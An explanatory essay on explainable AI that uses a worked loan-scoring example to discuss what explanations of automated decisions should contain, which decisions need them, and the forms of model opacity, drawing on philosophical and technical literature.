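# What to explain about an automated decision, to whom, and why

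## What does it mean to explain an automated decision?

An automated decision is one that an organisation reaches wholly or partly by computer. Banks use such systems to grant or refuse loans, hospitals to recommend treatments or distribute donor organs, and employers to sift job applications. In early systems, people wrote the rules by hand. For example, MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, diagnosed bacterial infections by working through a set of if-then statements. Most current systems use a learned model instead. A model is a function that turns facts about a case into an output, such as a score, a label or a text, and a learned model is one that an algorithm has fitted to data about past cases. The fitted function may contain millions of variables that depend on one another, and the engineers who trained it often cannot say why it produced a particular output.

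The field of explainable AI developed around that difficulty, and its vocabulary is still unsettled. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) compares four competing definitions of "explanation" and proposes a fifth, in which an explanation is a piece of information that contributes to somebody's understanding of something, in a context and with a goal. Philosophers call that "something" the explanandum; a plainer name is the target of explanation. According to *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, the target is usually a model or a model's decision. But "decision" can mean either the model's output or what people then do with it, two things that *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI* (Yao, 2021) distinguishes.

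### One refusal, many questions

A small example makes the differences visible. Suppose that average income is £40,000, with a standard deviation (a measure of how widely incomes spread around the average) of £10,000. An applicant for a loan earns £30,000 and lives in a neighbourhood whose wealth is two standard deviations below average. The lender's model does nothing except standardise income, that is, count how many standard deviations it lies above or below the average:

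score = (income − £40,000) / £10,000

The applicant scores −1. The lender approves anyone who scores at least −0.5, which corresponds to an income of £35,000, so it refuses this applicant. The lender also has the neighbourhood figure on file, but the formula does not use it.

This model is transparent and simple enough for the applicant to check by hand, but the question "why was I refused?" is still ambiguous. The applicant may want to know which facts produced the score (income did, the neighbourhood did not), why they were refused when a neighbour was accepted, what income would have been enough, which changes are within reach, or how the lender treats applicants in general. *GFGE* (2026), a paper that tries to unify methods of explanation, gives much the same list: people may ask for a reason, a comparison with another case, an account of what would have happened otherwise, a change they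 could make, or the overall pattern.

The question may also concern something other than the formula. The lender's record may be wrong. Buchholz (2022), in *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, imagines an applicant who blames a low salary for a refusal when the true cause was two transposed digits on the form. Or the applicant may be asking why income should count as a sign that someone will repay, which is a question about the world. Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025), in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, note that a person can give a full and valid explanation of a model that is wrong about the world, and the loan formula could be such a model. The applicant may also be asking about the cut-off, since the same score would have secured the loan if the lender had set the cut-off at −1. Finally, the applicant may object to the use of any formula. Yao uses the term "role-explanation"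 for an account that justifies the use of a model by its place in a social setting, and distinguishes it from accounts of a model's mechanism, of its general behaviour and of what a single output means.

So a transparent model removes one obstacle to answering the applicant and leaves the lender still having to find out what the question was.

### Four ways to produce an explanation

Most technical work addresses the narrower problem of how to explain what a complex model did. Four approaches come up often.

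Feature attribution assigns each of a model's inputs a number for its share of the output. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) requires these numbers, added to a baseline that represents the average case, to equal the output. For the refused applicant, income receives −1 and the neighbourhood 0.

LIME ("local interpretable model-agnostic explanations") approximates a complex model with a simpler one near a single case. The method, described in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), generates many variations on the case, records the complex model's output for each, and fits a simple model to the results, giving the nearest variations the most weight. If a model has diagnosed a patient with flu, the explanation might list sneezing and headache as evidence for the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

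A counterfactual explanation states what change in the inputs would have changed the output. For example, a lender might tell a rejected applicant, "If your income had been £35,000, we would have approved the loan." Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed such explanations in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017), partly because a lender can give them without describing the inside of the model.

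The remaining approach is to use a model simple enough to read directly, so that it needs no separate explanation. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) reports that a list of three rules based only on age and number of past crimes predicts re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use and that needs more than 130 factors. The loan formula is also simple enough to read, and even Lundberg and Lee hold that the best explanation of such a model is the model itself.

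Applied to the loan, these approaches produce a pair of numbers, an income figure, and a formula. LIME adds little here because the formula is already a straight line. All three statements are true, but that does not show which of them, if any, explains the refusal to the person who asked.

### When a reason becomes an explanation

Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, argue that giving a true reason for a decision is not enough by itself to explain it. Their first example is a bank that tells a refused applicant that "the algorithm outputted a 'no'". This reason is true, but it explains the refusal no better than "because I said so" explains why a child can't have a second piece of candy.

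Besold and Uckelman argue against the view that explanation is a relation between truths that holds or fails regardless of who is asking. The philosopher Robert Nozick held a version of this view in which nothing explains itself and no two truths explain each other. Besold and Uckelman reply with an example from mathematics. The Axiom of Choice and Zorn's Lemma are equivalent, so a mathematician can derive either from the other, and which one seems to explain the other depends partly on which a student learned first. A follower of Nozick could answer that the student has only found one direction more helpful. That is a fair answer in metaphysics, but anyone who gives it concedes that how helpful an explanation is depends on the person, which is what matters for the bank. Besold and Uckelman also limit their claim to practical explanations, the kind people ask of one another and of automated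 systems.

Their main illustration is the question of why a car is red, which they answer differently in five settings. In a physics lesson, the car is red because it reflects light with wavelengths between roughly 625 and 740 nanometres. For police who were looking for a blue car with that number plate, it is red because someone painted it red. In a workshop with an order to turn red cars blue, it is red because no one has painted it blue. At a dealership that sells a red version of a usually blue model, it is red because red is the owner's favourite colour. Among friends who know that the owner normally prefers other colours, it is red because the dealer had only red cars. All five answers can be reasons for the car's colour, but the physics answer would not help the police.

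From this, Besold and Uckelman derive three conditions that a reason must meet to count as an explanation in a given context. It must be relevant to the purpose of the question, enable the hearer to act in a more informed way, and be at least approximately true. They require only approximate truth because superseded theories have still explained things. For example, each model of the atom, from Thomson's through Bohr's to the wave-mechanical one, allowed physicists to do more than the one before.

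The bank's "no" fails on relevance and on power to act. "Your income was £5,000 below our threshold" passes on both, at least for an applicant who can look for better-paid work or check the figure on the form. That sentence is irrelevant to an inspector who wants to know whether the lender penalises poor districts. The useful fact for the inspector is that the neighbourhood contributes 0 to the score. The truth condition rules out answers such as "because you live in a poor neighbourhood". An applicant would find that answer relevant and could act on it by moving house, but moving would change nothing because the score depends on income alone.

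Besold and Uckelman set aside the question of how true an explanation must be, but their own example shows why this is awkward. Someone who hears that Zeus causes thunder has an answer that satisfies curiosity and suggests a course of action, namely a sacrifice. Besold and Uckelman conclude that this is "not very good" as an explanation, so they treat truth as a matter of degree. But they had earlier made approximate truth a condition for being an explanation at all. The difference matters in practice to a lender, because any simplified account of a complex model is false somewhere. The lender needs to know whether the error makes the account a weaker explanation or no explanation.

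They also accept that nobody can determine for another person whether something is an explanation, because each person's beliefs are private. A lender that sends every refused applicant the same letter therefore can't be sure that it explains the decision to all of them. For AI systems, they also require that the recipient feel that the search is over. That seems too strict, because an applicant who distrusts the lender may never feel satisfied, however good the account, and also too lax, because a trusting applicant may stop asking too soon.

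### Fitting the instrument to the end

If the right explanation depends on context, someone has to specify the context before anyone can choose a method. Buchholz offers a scheme for doing this, drawn from means-end epistemology, a branch of the theory of knowledge that judges methods of forming beliefs by whether they serve the thinker's aims. Its basic rule is that a person with a given aim ought to adopt a means if and only if it furthers that aim. For example, someone who wants to drive in a nail ought to use a hammer.

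On this account, an explanation has a topic (what someone explains), a stakeholder (to whom), a goal (why) and an instrument (how). The topic and stakeholder together determine the epistemic end, which is for that person to understand that aspect of the system. The same loan applicant might ask why the lender turned down the application and later ask how the model works internally, and those requests call for different instruments. The goal is what the understanding is for, such as overturning the decision. Buchholz recommends working backwards from the goal to the understanding that would serve it, and then to the instrument that would produce that understanding. An instrument is appropriate if and only if it furthers the epistemic end, so it can be appropriate even if the understanding it produces does nothing for the goal.

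The "only if" half of "if and only if" excludes any tool, however popular, that does not serve the end in question. The "if" half gives a tool that does serve the end a claim to adoption, and Buchholz maintains that this claim holds in principle even where privacy or proprietary software prevents the tool's use. This need not oblige a lender to use every tool that would help. The rule usually identifies several suitable tools, and fewer as the end is described more precisely.

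LIME and counterfactual explanations fill the four places differently:

| | LIME | Counterfactual explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | predictions in one region of the data | the relation between inputs and output |
| Stakeholder | people who operate the system or decide with its help | the person about whom the lender decides |
| Goal | trust in the system | understanding a decision, contesting it, or getting a better one later |
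| Instrument | a simpler model fitted near the case | a statement of what would have had to be different |

Asking which of the two methods is better therefore leaves out most of the question. The table also shows why the goal needs to be stated precisely. "Trust" could mean that users should trust the system more, or that they should trust it when it deserves trust. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a classifier that sorted online messages into those about Christianity and those about atheism with 94% accuracy on test data. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have no connection with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The explanation was valuable because it gave people a reason not to trust the classifier. An organisation that wanted only to make its staff comfortable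 with the classifier would have judged the same explanation a failure.

Counterfactuals are meant to help people understand a decision, contest it, and get a better result. Buchholz considers the statement about income suitable for understanding and contesting a refusal, but a poor guide to getting a better result, because it describes the model and ignores how one change in a person's life can cause others.

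Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, quantify the general idea by defining an explanation's value as the amount it raises the expected score of a decision. To calculate this, a researcher must specify the available actions, the unknown fact on which success depends, the probability of that fact, and a score for each combination of action and fact. For example, a doctor deciding whether to order a biopsy might score 1 for a biopsy that finds disease, 0 for an unnecessary one, and something in between for not ordering one.

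Guo and colleagues then prove that a perfectly rational doctor who already has the patient's data and the model's output, and who knows how these relate to disease, gains nothing from an explanation. The explanation method works from the same data and output, so it cannot add information about the patient. Explanations of this sort can help only because real people don't make full use of the information they have, and the most they can add is what perfect use of the data would add. In an illustration with chest X-rays, Guo and colleagues put that maximum at about 0.12 points, roughly a quarter more than the best policy that treats all patients alike. The proof does not cover the refused applicant, who has never seen the formula or the cut-off and so learns something new from the figure of £35,000.

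Neither framework establishes which goals are worth pursuing. Guo and colleagues need a table of scores, which somebody has to supply. Buchholz's rule selects instruments once a goal is in place, but his account has no rule about whose goal that should be. Yao, summarising earlier work on the parties involved, reports that organisations which deploy AI tend to want acceptance and legal compliance, while the people it affects want fairness. Suppose the lender's goal is fewer complaints. The sentence about £35,000 may serve that goal well, because it is true and short, gives the applicant something to do, and draws no attention to the fact that the lender chose the cut-off. If the applicant's goal is to find out whether that cut-off is defensible, the same sentence is nearly useless. Buchholz's account gives the correct verdict in both cases, but it provides no way to decide which goal the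 lender should serve, or whether the applicant is entitled to an explanation at all.

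## Which decisions need an explanation?

In 2018 the philosopher Luciano Floridi and colleagues argued that when AI systems make "socially significant decisions", people should have access to a clear and accurate account of how the system reached them. They called this the principle of explicability and placed it beside four older principles of medical ethics: doing good, avoiding harm, respecting autonomy and being just. The principle covers how a system works and who is responsible for that. Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, lists similar principles from Microsoft, Google and other organisations, and argues that they all apply the requirement to the wrong thing.

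### Robbins's catch

The argument runs as follows:

1. Whether a decision needs an explanation depends on the decision and the harm it could do. It does not depend on what kind of entity makes it.
2. The purpose of explaining a potentially harmful decision is to let a person accept, disregard, challenge or overrule it.
3. A person can do this only if they already know which considerations are acceptable grounds for the decision.
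4. Anyone who knows which considerations are acceptable can write them into an ordinary program.
5. Therefore, wherever a decision needs an explanation, there is no need for machine learning.

Robbins illustrates the first step with an example from parenting. When his daughter hits her brother, he demands an explanation. When she suddenly starts to dance and can't say why, he lets it go, because nobody is hurt. It would be odd to conclude that children in general must be explicable. Similarly, if a principle for AI applies only to "socially significant" decisions, the need for an explanation comes from the decision's significance. A bank clerk who refuses a loan on a hunch owes an explanation as much as a bank that uses a neural network does.

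Robbins can therefore approve of opaque models for many useful tasks. A bank's fraud detector may lock a credit card until the customer confirms a purchase. A system that listens to emergency calls detects cardiac arrest about 30 seconds faster than human operators, with 93% accuracy compared with their 73%. An image classifier may flag a mole as malignant, and a doctor then takes a biopsy. Robbins thinks people should judge all these systems by how often they are right.

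Robbins's examples are less harmless than he suggests. He says the emergency-call system cannot cause harm, because a caller whose cardiac arrest it misses is no worse off than without the system. But he concedes in a footnote that operators may stop noticing cases the system doesn't flag. The mole classifier can also cause harm, because a biopsy follows only if it reports that a mole is malignant. If it wrongly reports that the mole is benign, the patient goes home and nobody discovers the mistake until later.

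Robbins also accepts that the mole classifier performs worse on dark skin, and he treats this as a performance problem that explanations would not solve. That seems right, since a table of error rates by skin colour would reveal the problem and an explanation of one output probably would not. But then we can't use potential harm alone to decide which decisions need explaining, because some harmful decisions mainly need better testing.

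The catch comes in the last three steps. Suppose a lender's model produces an explanation for each refusal. A loan officer can then overrule a refusal based on the applicant's height and the neighbours' skin colour, and let stand one based on the applicant's debts and rent. To do either, the officer must already know which grounds are acceptable, so Robbins concludes that the lender could have programmed those grounds directly.

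People can't use an explanation to control a decision if they don't know which reasons for it are good. Robbins imagines an algorithm that paints a modern picture and explains every brushstroke. There is no agreed list of good reasons for a brushstroke, so no one could use the explanation to reject one. An explanation might still reveal something new, such as a link between an eye colour and a disease, but once researchers have confirmed the link, they can program that in too.

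### From acceptable reasons to a working rule

The step from knowing the acceptable considerations to programming them is the weakest. Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, replies that people can often judge a decision and the reasons for it even if they can't write down a procedure for making it. Most people can tell whether someone has correctly identified a cat, and on the right basis, but can't define a cat in terms a computer could use. They can also recognise good driving but can't fully describe how they drive. Engineers turned to machine learning because rules for such abilities proved hard to write.

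The loan example shows the same gap in a case where the considerations are easy to name. Suppose the lender permits only income and existing debt as grounds for a decision. It measures both in standard deviations from the average and uses this formula:

score = a × income − b × debt

One applicant is a standard deviation above average on both income and debt. Another is average on both and so scores 0 whatever the weights. If a is 2 and b is 1, the first applicant scores 1 and ranks above the second. If a is 1 and b is 2, the first applicant scores −1 and ranks below the second. The permitted considerations are the same in both cases, so the lender cannot choose between the rankings from those considerations alone. Records of who repaid past loans would help, and machine learning fits weights to records of that kind.

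So machine learning is still useful despite the catch, but the lender may not need an *opaque* model. Two fitted weights are easy to read, and if they predict repayment as well as a neural network does, the lender has little reason to prefer the network. Rudin takes a similar position on criminal-risk scores. How often simple models do as well is an empirical question, but *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) cites four studies that found no clear trade-off between accuracy and explainability.

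The third step also requires more knowledge than a loan officer needs. An officer who knows only that race is a forbidden ground can overrule a refusal that relies on it, even without a view on how to weigh debt against income. The officer needs an explanation to see that the refusal relied on race, but doesn't need a full list of acceptable grounds.

Cheon (2025), in *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics*, objects instead to the second step, because Robbins assumes that explanations serve only to help the person using the system control it. Cheon thinks they also help make the system worthy of the trust of the people it affects. On this view explicability is a prima facie duty, one that holds unless a weightier consideration overrides it. The need for speed might override it in an emergency, for example, or the need for accuracy in a diagnosis. This turns Floridi's principle into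 a default, which would allow the emergency-call system to operate. But Cheon applies the duty only in "morally significant" situations, so still needs a test for which situations those are.

Medical ethicists have argued over whether explicability should be a principle of its own. Sceptics say that the four older principles already require doctors to explain themselves, since a patient can't properly consent to a treatment or appeal against a decision without understanding it. Defenders reply that a separate principle is needed because doctors who know nothing about how a system works can't tell whether using it satisfies the other four. The disagreement makes little difference to which decisions need explaining, because both sides derive the need from the same concerns about harm, autonomy and justice.

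### What the person deciding needs

Buijsman's 2026 paper contains a different kind of reply, aimed at people who think only outcomes matter. In high-stakes settings, a person usually sees the system's output and then makes the final decision. An accurate system improves the result only if that person follows it when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong, and people are bad at this.

In one experiment that Buijsman describes, participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive, some with advice from a system that was right 86% of the time. People without the advice were right 55.5% of the time, and people with it 53.9%. When participants disagreed with the system, they kept their original answer in 72% of cases. In another study, people relied too much on the system. Among 181 professional recruiters who evaluated 44 job candidates, those helped by a system with 85% accuracy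 did worse than those helped by one with 75% accuracy, and they spent less time and effort on the task.

These results show that the accuracy of the final decision can differ from the system's, but they don't yet show that explanations would help. Buijsman acknowledges that adding feature attributions or counterfactuals to a system's advice has improved people's decisions little or not at all. He points out that people in these studies were also no better at predicting what the system would do, and infers that the methods had failed to explain it. In a few studies, people did rely on the advice less blindly when the explanations were tailored to make it easy to check. Buijsman's reading of the evidence is reasonable, but it means that the argument rests largely on better explanations than most systems can now give.

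Perhaps for this reason, Buijsman argues that people must be able to explain the final decision, but not necessarily every high-stakes system used to reach it. A well-designed process can meet this requirement with an opaque model inside it. For example, a system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, can suggest possible diagnoses and further tests. The doctor then makes the diagnosis from the test results and can explain it without mentioning the system. Similarly, a health insurer can let a model approve claims automatically but send every claim below a certain score to an employee, who evaluates it without AI assistance. Everyone whose claim the insurer rejects can therefore get reasons from a person.

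The insurance example fits Robbins's view that whether an explanation is needed depends on the decision, and that some decisions (here, approvals) don't need one. But it also shows that machine learning can be useful in a process that ends in a decision that does need explaining. The employee might still treat the referral itself as evidence against the claim. The insurer tries to avoid this by presenting referred claims as complicated cases that need human attention.

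### When someone can check the answer

Robbins (2025), in *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, asks whether anyone can verify an output independently. If a classifier labels a photograph as containing a cat, anyone can check by looking at the photograph, and if it labels a mole as cancerous, a biopsy can show whether it is. Moves in games also count as verifiable, because a game has a clear winner. When the Go program AlphaGo played its 37th move in the second game of its match against Lee Sedol, observers thought the move was strange or bad, but the rest of the game showed how good it was.

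Other outputs cannot be checked in this way. If a hiring system selects the "best" candidate and that person does well in the job, someone the employer rejected might still have done better. Robbins treats loan refusals the same way. He also includes the output of generative AI, because readers can verify the factual claims in a text, but there is no fact that makes the text itself the correct one.

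Robbins denies that post hoc explanation has ethical value for either verifiable or unverifiable outputs, though he agrees that the unverifiable ones are the more interesting case. For a verifiable output, the check already provides whatever control an explanation was supposed to provide. A doctor who has the biopsy result gains nothing of ethical importance from learning that the classifier reacted to the edge of the mole. For an unverifiable output, people need to evaluate the considerations behind it, and a post hoc method can only estimate them. Robbins compares this to asking an outside committee to work out why a hiring committee chose someone, using only the applications and the result. Such an estimate could easily miss a combination of innocent-looking inputs that stands in for race. He recommends avoiding opaque models wherever a decision has to be interpretable.

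The argument about verifiable outputs works only if someone checks them. Nobody takes a biopsy of a mole the classifier called benign. Lenders face the same problem. They find out whether an applicant would have repaid only if they make the loan, so a mistaken refusal leaves no evidence of the mistake.

The argument about unverifiable outputs shows that a post hoc explanation can't rule out problems with a model. Even if the explanation doesn't mention race, the model may be using a proxy for it. But an explanation can give people a reason to distrust a model, as LIME did with the classifier that took the word "Posting" as a sign of atheism. That has some ethical value, even if further tests are needed to confirm the problem. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* goes further, arguing that even approximate explanations can make clinicians working with AI more accurate and help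 them justify their decisions. The claim about accuracy is hard to reconcile with most of the studies that Buijsman cites, but the claim about justification doesn't depend on it.

### Accuracy in medicine

Some philosophers hold that tested accuracy is enough even when the stakes are high and no explanation is available. Alex John London defended this view in 2019 by pointing to ordinary medical practice. As Buijsman recounts, doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, though its mechanism is still uncertain. Good evidence that these drugs worked was sufficient for doctors to use them.

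London adds that confidence in explanations has sometimes harmed patients. For example, surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed they were wrong. He concludes that hospitals should choose diagnostic systems by their accuracy. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" because hospitals that choose a simpler but less accurate system will miss diseases and send some patients for unnecessary tests.

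Buijsman objects to London's comparison of decisions with treatments. A doctor who can't say how lithium works can still say why she prescribed it, citing the patient's symptoms and trial results. A diagnostic model does the job of the doctor's reasoning, so its opacity shouldn't be compared with a drug's unknown mechanism. A defender of London could answer that "this system is right about nine patients in ten" is the same sort of reason as "this drug helped most patients in the trial". That is a fair answer, and Buijsman allows that we may value doctors for their track record. But citing the system's success rate gives every patient the same reason, so it doesn't help a doctor who suspects that her patient is an exception.

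A model for predicting deaths from pneumonia, which London also discusses, shows how serious this can be. The model gave patients with asthma a lower risk of dying. That was accurate, but only because hospitals had been sending these patients straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment kept more of them alive. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have denied that treatment to people who needed it. Testing the model's accuracy on past cases would not have revealed the problem, but a doctor who could see how asthma affected its predictions might have noticed.

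According to Cheon, nobody needs to explain how a pill works if it is safe and effective and doctors know when to use it and when not to. Doctors know this about aspirin, but they would not have known it about an opaque version of the pneumonia model. On this view, London is right that a mechanism can remain unknown, but nobody can tell from a good accuracy figure alone where the system will fail.

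Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard make a more practical objection in *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI*. Clinicians may prefer interpretable systems to more accurate opaque ones, which gives designers a reason to build interpretable systems, because patients don't benefit from a system their doctors won't use. London could reply that hospitals should try to change the doctors' minds, but they might not succeed, since participants in the hotel-review experiment often ignored good advice.

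### A double standard?

London's comparison with doctors raises the wider question of whether critics ask more of machines than of people. Zerilli, Knott, Maclaurin and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, think critics do, perhaps because they overestimate how transparent people are. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, reconstructs the reasoning in two premises: opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and if that is so, the concern that these systems should be more transparent is mistaken.

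The first premise has some support. People often can't identify what caused their own choices, and judges, recruiters and doctors do not explain every decision. The psychologist Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues found in experiments that people demand less transparency from human decision-makers than from algorithms. Bonezzi and colleagues attribute this to people's mistaken belief that they understand how others decide, according to Young (2022), who summarised the research for the British Psychological Society. That belief would explain why a double standard exists, but not settle whether it is justified.

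The second premise is more doubtful. If recruiters are as opaque as the systems that replace them, perhaps recruiters should explain more. Robbins's first step suggests this, since it makes the need for an explanation depend on the decision. A rejected applicant has the same complaint whether a person or a model made the decision, and an employer could treat the two alike by raising the standard for both.

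Günther and Kasirzadeh argue in *Algorithmic and human decision making* that algorithms should meet a higher standard than people in two kinds of situation. Some differences between people and models seem relevant. Doctors share training and professional norms, so a colleague can often reconstruct why a doctor made a decision even if the doctor can't say. A model fitted to data has no such background to consult. One model may also decide many thousands of cases and repeat a mistake in every similar case, whereas a recruiter's bad habit affects only the people that recruiter sees.

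These differences are compatible with Robbins's view that the need for explanation comes from the decision. They affect how much a decision-maker must provide to meet that need. A hospital might reasonably accept a brief note from an experienced doctor and require much more from the supplier of a new model.

### Four tests

The dispute suggests at least four tests for whether a decision needs an explanation. The *stakes* test, Robbins's from 2019, is whether the decision could seriously harm someone. The *verifiability* test, which draws on his later distinction, is whether the result is hard to check independently. The *discretion* test is whether the decision involved weighing considerations that reasonable people could weigh differently, as hiring committees do. The *public power* test is whether the decision exercises authority over people. Buijsman reports that the philosopher Seth Lazar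 takes this last approach, holding that power needs to be legitimate even if it produces the best possible results.

The tests often disagree. In the table, "yes" means that the test calls for an explanation.

| Decision | Stakes | Verifiability | Discretion | Public power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A classifier reports that a mole is benign | yes | yes, unless someone takes a biopsy | no | no |
| A private employer's system rejects a job applicant | yes | yes | yes | no |
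| A streaming service recommends a film | no | yes | yes | no |
| A council's camera system issues a small parking fine, with a photograph | no | no | no | yes |
| A benefits office cuts a payment by a fixed formula | yes | no | no | yes |

The film recommendation is a problem for a test based on verifiability or discretion alone. Nobody can prove that it was the best film to suggest, and tastes differ, but few people would say that the streaming service must explain the recommendation. Those two tests seem to apply only above a minimum level of stakes. The parking fine is a problem for the stakes test, because most drivers would expect the council to give its reasons however small the fine is.

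The benefits case shows that whether a decision is verifiable depends on who is checking it. The office can easily check the calculation because it has the formula and the claimant's recorded income. The claimant can check it only after the office has disclosed both, and that disclosure would already be an explanation of the decision. If the recorded income is wrong, the claimant may be the only person who could notice. So even if the office sees no need to explain a decision that anyone with the file can verify, the claimant who lost the money may need an explanation.

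## What state is an explanation meant to avoid?

People often call a system a "black box" when they can't see why it produced a decision, but the phrase covers several conditions. The benefits office understood its own formula, so it could explain the decision to the claimant in a letter. A bank can't do this if its own engineers can't follow its model.

Jenna Burrell (2016) distinguished three forms of opacity in machine learning. Organisations keep their methods secret, most people lack the training to read code, and learned models handle many variables at once in ways that don't match human reasoning. *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) keeps the first two, recasts the third as a problem of complexity called inscrutability, and adds a condition called nonintuitiveness.

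### Four conditions and their remedies

A lender can keep secret both that it scores applicants and how it calculates the score. The remedy for both is disclosure. Lenders may resist because the method was expensive to develop, or because they expect applicants to manipulate their scores. Selbst and Barocas point out that some of this manipulation would be harmless. An applicant who pays off debts to raise a score may have also become more likely to repay.

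Publishing the lender's source code may not be enough, because most applicants can't read it without education or help from someone who has it. Neither secrecy nor technical language is unique to machine learning, since a human loan officer can also hide the reasons for a refusal or give them in jargon.

Complexity is different because even an expert with full access may be unable to understand a complex model. Selbst and Barocas call a model inscrutable when its rules are so numerous, complicated and dependent on one another that nobody can make sense of them by inspection. Their test is whether a person can simulate the model mentally by working out what it would do with given inputs. The lender's income formula passes easily because it is linear (each extra £1,000 raises the score by 0.1), monotonic (more income never lowers the score), continuous (the score never jumps) and low-dimensional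 (it has only one input). A model that lacks these properties is harder to simulate.

In 1980, the legal scholar Winnie Taylor described a real credit-scoring system that lacked all four. Applicants got 39 points if they had lived at their address for less than six months, 30 if they had lived there between six months and about a year and a half, and 27 if they had lived there up to about three and a half years. They didn't get 39 again until they had lived there for seven and a half years.

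Anyone can learn that rule in a minute, so the rule alone doesn't make a model inscrutable. Interdependence among the factors is a bigger obstacle to understanding. Suppose a lender uses ten factors and divides each into five bands. If every band carries a fixed number of points, the whole model fits in a table of 50 numbers, and an applicant can find their score by looking up ten of them and adding. If the effect of each factor depends on all the others, the table needs 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 entries.

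The remedy for inscrutability is a description of the rules that people can understand, and such a description has to leave something out. Engineers often produce one with a separate method, such as feature attribution. Durán and Jongsma, who write on trust in medical AI, object that this only shifts the problem to the method, because people then need a reason to believe that it describes the model correctly. Buijsman replies that this need for further reasons ends with some methods. A counterfactual explanation doesn't make the model transparent, but the change it names would in fact alter the output.

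### When the rule is clear and still makes no sense

Now suppose the lender notices that people who apply on Tuesdays repay more often than others, and adds 0.5 to their scores. The applicant who earns £30,000 scores −1 on a Monday and doesn't get the loan, but scores −0.5 on a Tuesday and gets it. The lender has disclosed the rule, so anyone can calculate the score, but the applicant can't tell whether the rule is reasonable.

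Selbst and Barocas call such a rule nonintuitive rather than counterintuitive, because "counterintuitive" suggests the opposite of what people expect, and here people have no intuitive expectation.

The applicant still doesn't know why the rule is what it is. Perhaps a large local employer pays its staff on Tuesdays, so people who apply then tend to have steady jobs. If nearly all of those staff are men, the bonus may also be discriminatory. Or perhaps the pattern was a coincidence in the lender's records and won't recur. The formula is the same either way, so describing it can't show which explanation is true. Removing inscrutability can therefore leave nonintuitiveness in place, but it is still a necessary first step, because nobody can judge a rule without knowing it.

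A simple model does not necessarily avoid the problem. Rudin, who recommends simple models, notes that "explanation" in this field means an understanding of how a model works, not how the world works. Selbst and Barocas add that researchers who build such models to predict reoffending start with features that have an obvious connection to the outcome. A list of three rules based on what people eat for breakfast would be just as short, but nobody would understand why breakfast should predict reoffending.

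Some critics want models to rely on causes instead of correlations. Selbst and Barocas doubt that this would help. Mood, sleep and food may affect what a person does, so a true causal account of behaviour can be as strange as any correlation. A familiar causal story can also be false. They would rather have developers document how they built the model. The philosopher Sullivan argues that opacity is largely a problem of connecting a model to the thing it is about. On this view, the model's inner details matter less than the evidence that supports the features it relies on. The lender could supply such evidence for the Tuesday rule by finding out about payday, without learning anything new about its model.

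### Opaque to whom, and at what level?

The philosopher Paul Humphreys defined epistemic opacity in 2009. A process is opaque to a person at a given time if and only if the person does not then know every epistemically relevant element of it, roughly every element that bears on whether to believe the result. Because opacity depends on the person and the time, the loan formula can be transparent to the lender but opaque to the applicant, and become transparent to the applicant next week. Greif observes in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that people use "opacity" both for a property of AI systems and for the situation of the humans who deal with them, whereas Humphreys defines it as a relation between the two.

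His definition is demanding, since one missing element is enough to make a process opaque. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, prefers a version by Durán and Formanek, in which a process is opaque to someone who can't access and survey all the steps of its justification. This seems closer to what a refused applicant cares about. Müller points out that someone who asks why a bank rejected a credit card application wants reasons for the decision, not just its causes. He adds that people don't usually expect a complete justification.

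Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* sets aside ignorance caused by secrecy or lack of training and describes three kinds of knowledge that even skilled users may lack. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the abstract procedure that turns inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that procedure. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened when the program ran on one occasion, with particular data on a particular machine.

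A person can have any of these without the others. Engineers can trace every number through a small neural network and still not know what procedure it has learned. Cosmologists on the Dark Energy Survey knew what their model was supposed to calculate, but standard software for calculating it contained errors that nobody in the field had noticed.

Cosmic rays can cause a fault that only run transparency would reveal. When scientists send telescopes up on balloons, the rays sometimes flip bits in the equipment, turning a stored 1 into a 0 or the reverse. Suppose this happened in the lender's computer. An applicant earns £38,000, which the computer stores in binary as

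32,768 + 4,096 + 1,024 + 64 + 32 + 16

A cosmic ray switches off the bit worth 4,096, so the computer reads the income as £33,904. The formula then gives

score = (33,904 − 40,000) / 10,000 ≈ −0.61

The correct score is −0.2, so the lender refuses someone it should have approved. Neither an expert who studies the formula nor a programmer who reads the code will find anything wrong with it. If the lender enters the application again, it will get −0.2, which shows that something went wrong but not what. To find the error, someone needs a record of the values the computer used on that occasion.

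Faults in the input data are probably a more common problem for lenders and courts. Creel's example is a risk score used in sentencing that is based partly on the number of prior arrests. If police arrest members of one racial group more often for the same crimes, the score will reflect that bias, but people can't find it by examining the algorithm or the code. Creel treats this as a matter of run transparency, but that stretches the idea, because a complete record of the run would include the number of arrests but not how the police came to make them.

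### Opacity that experts cannot remove

Müller classifies opacity by who could remove it. Opacity is shallow if the people affected don't know how a system reached its output but the organisation could find out, standard if the experts don't know either, and deep if the experts couldn't possibly know.

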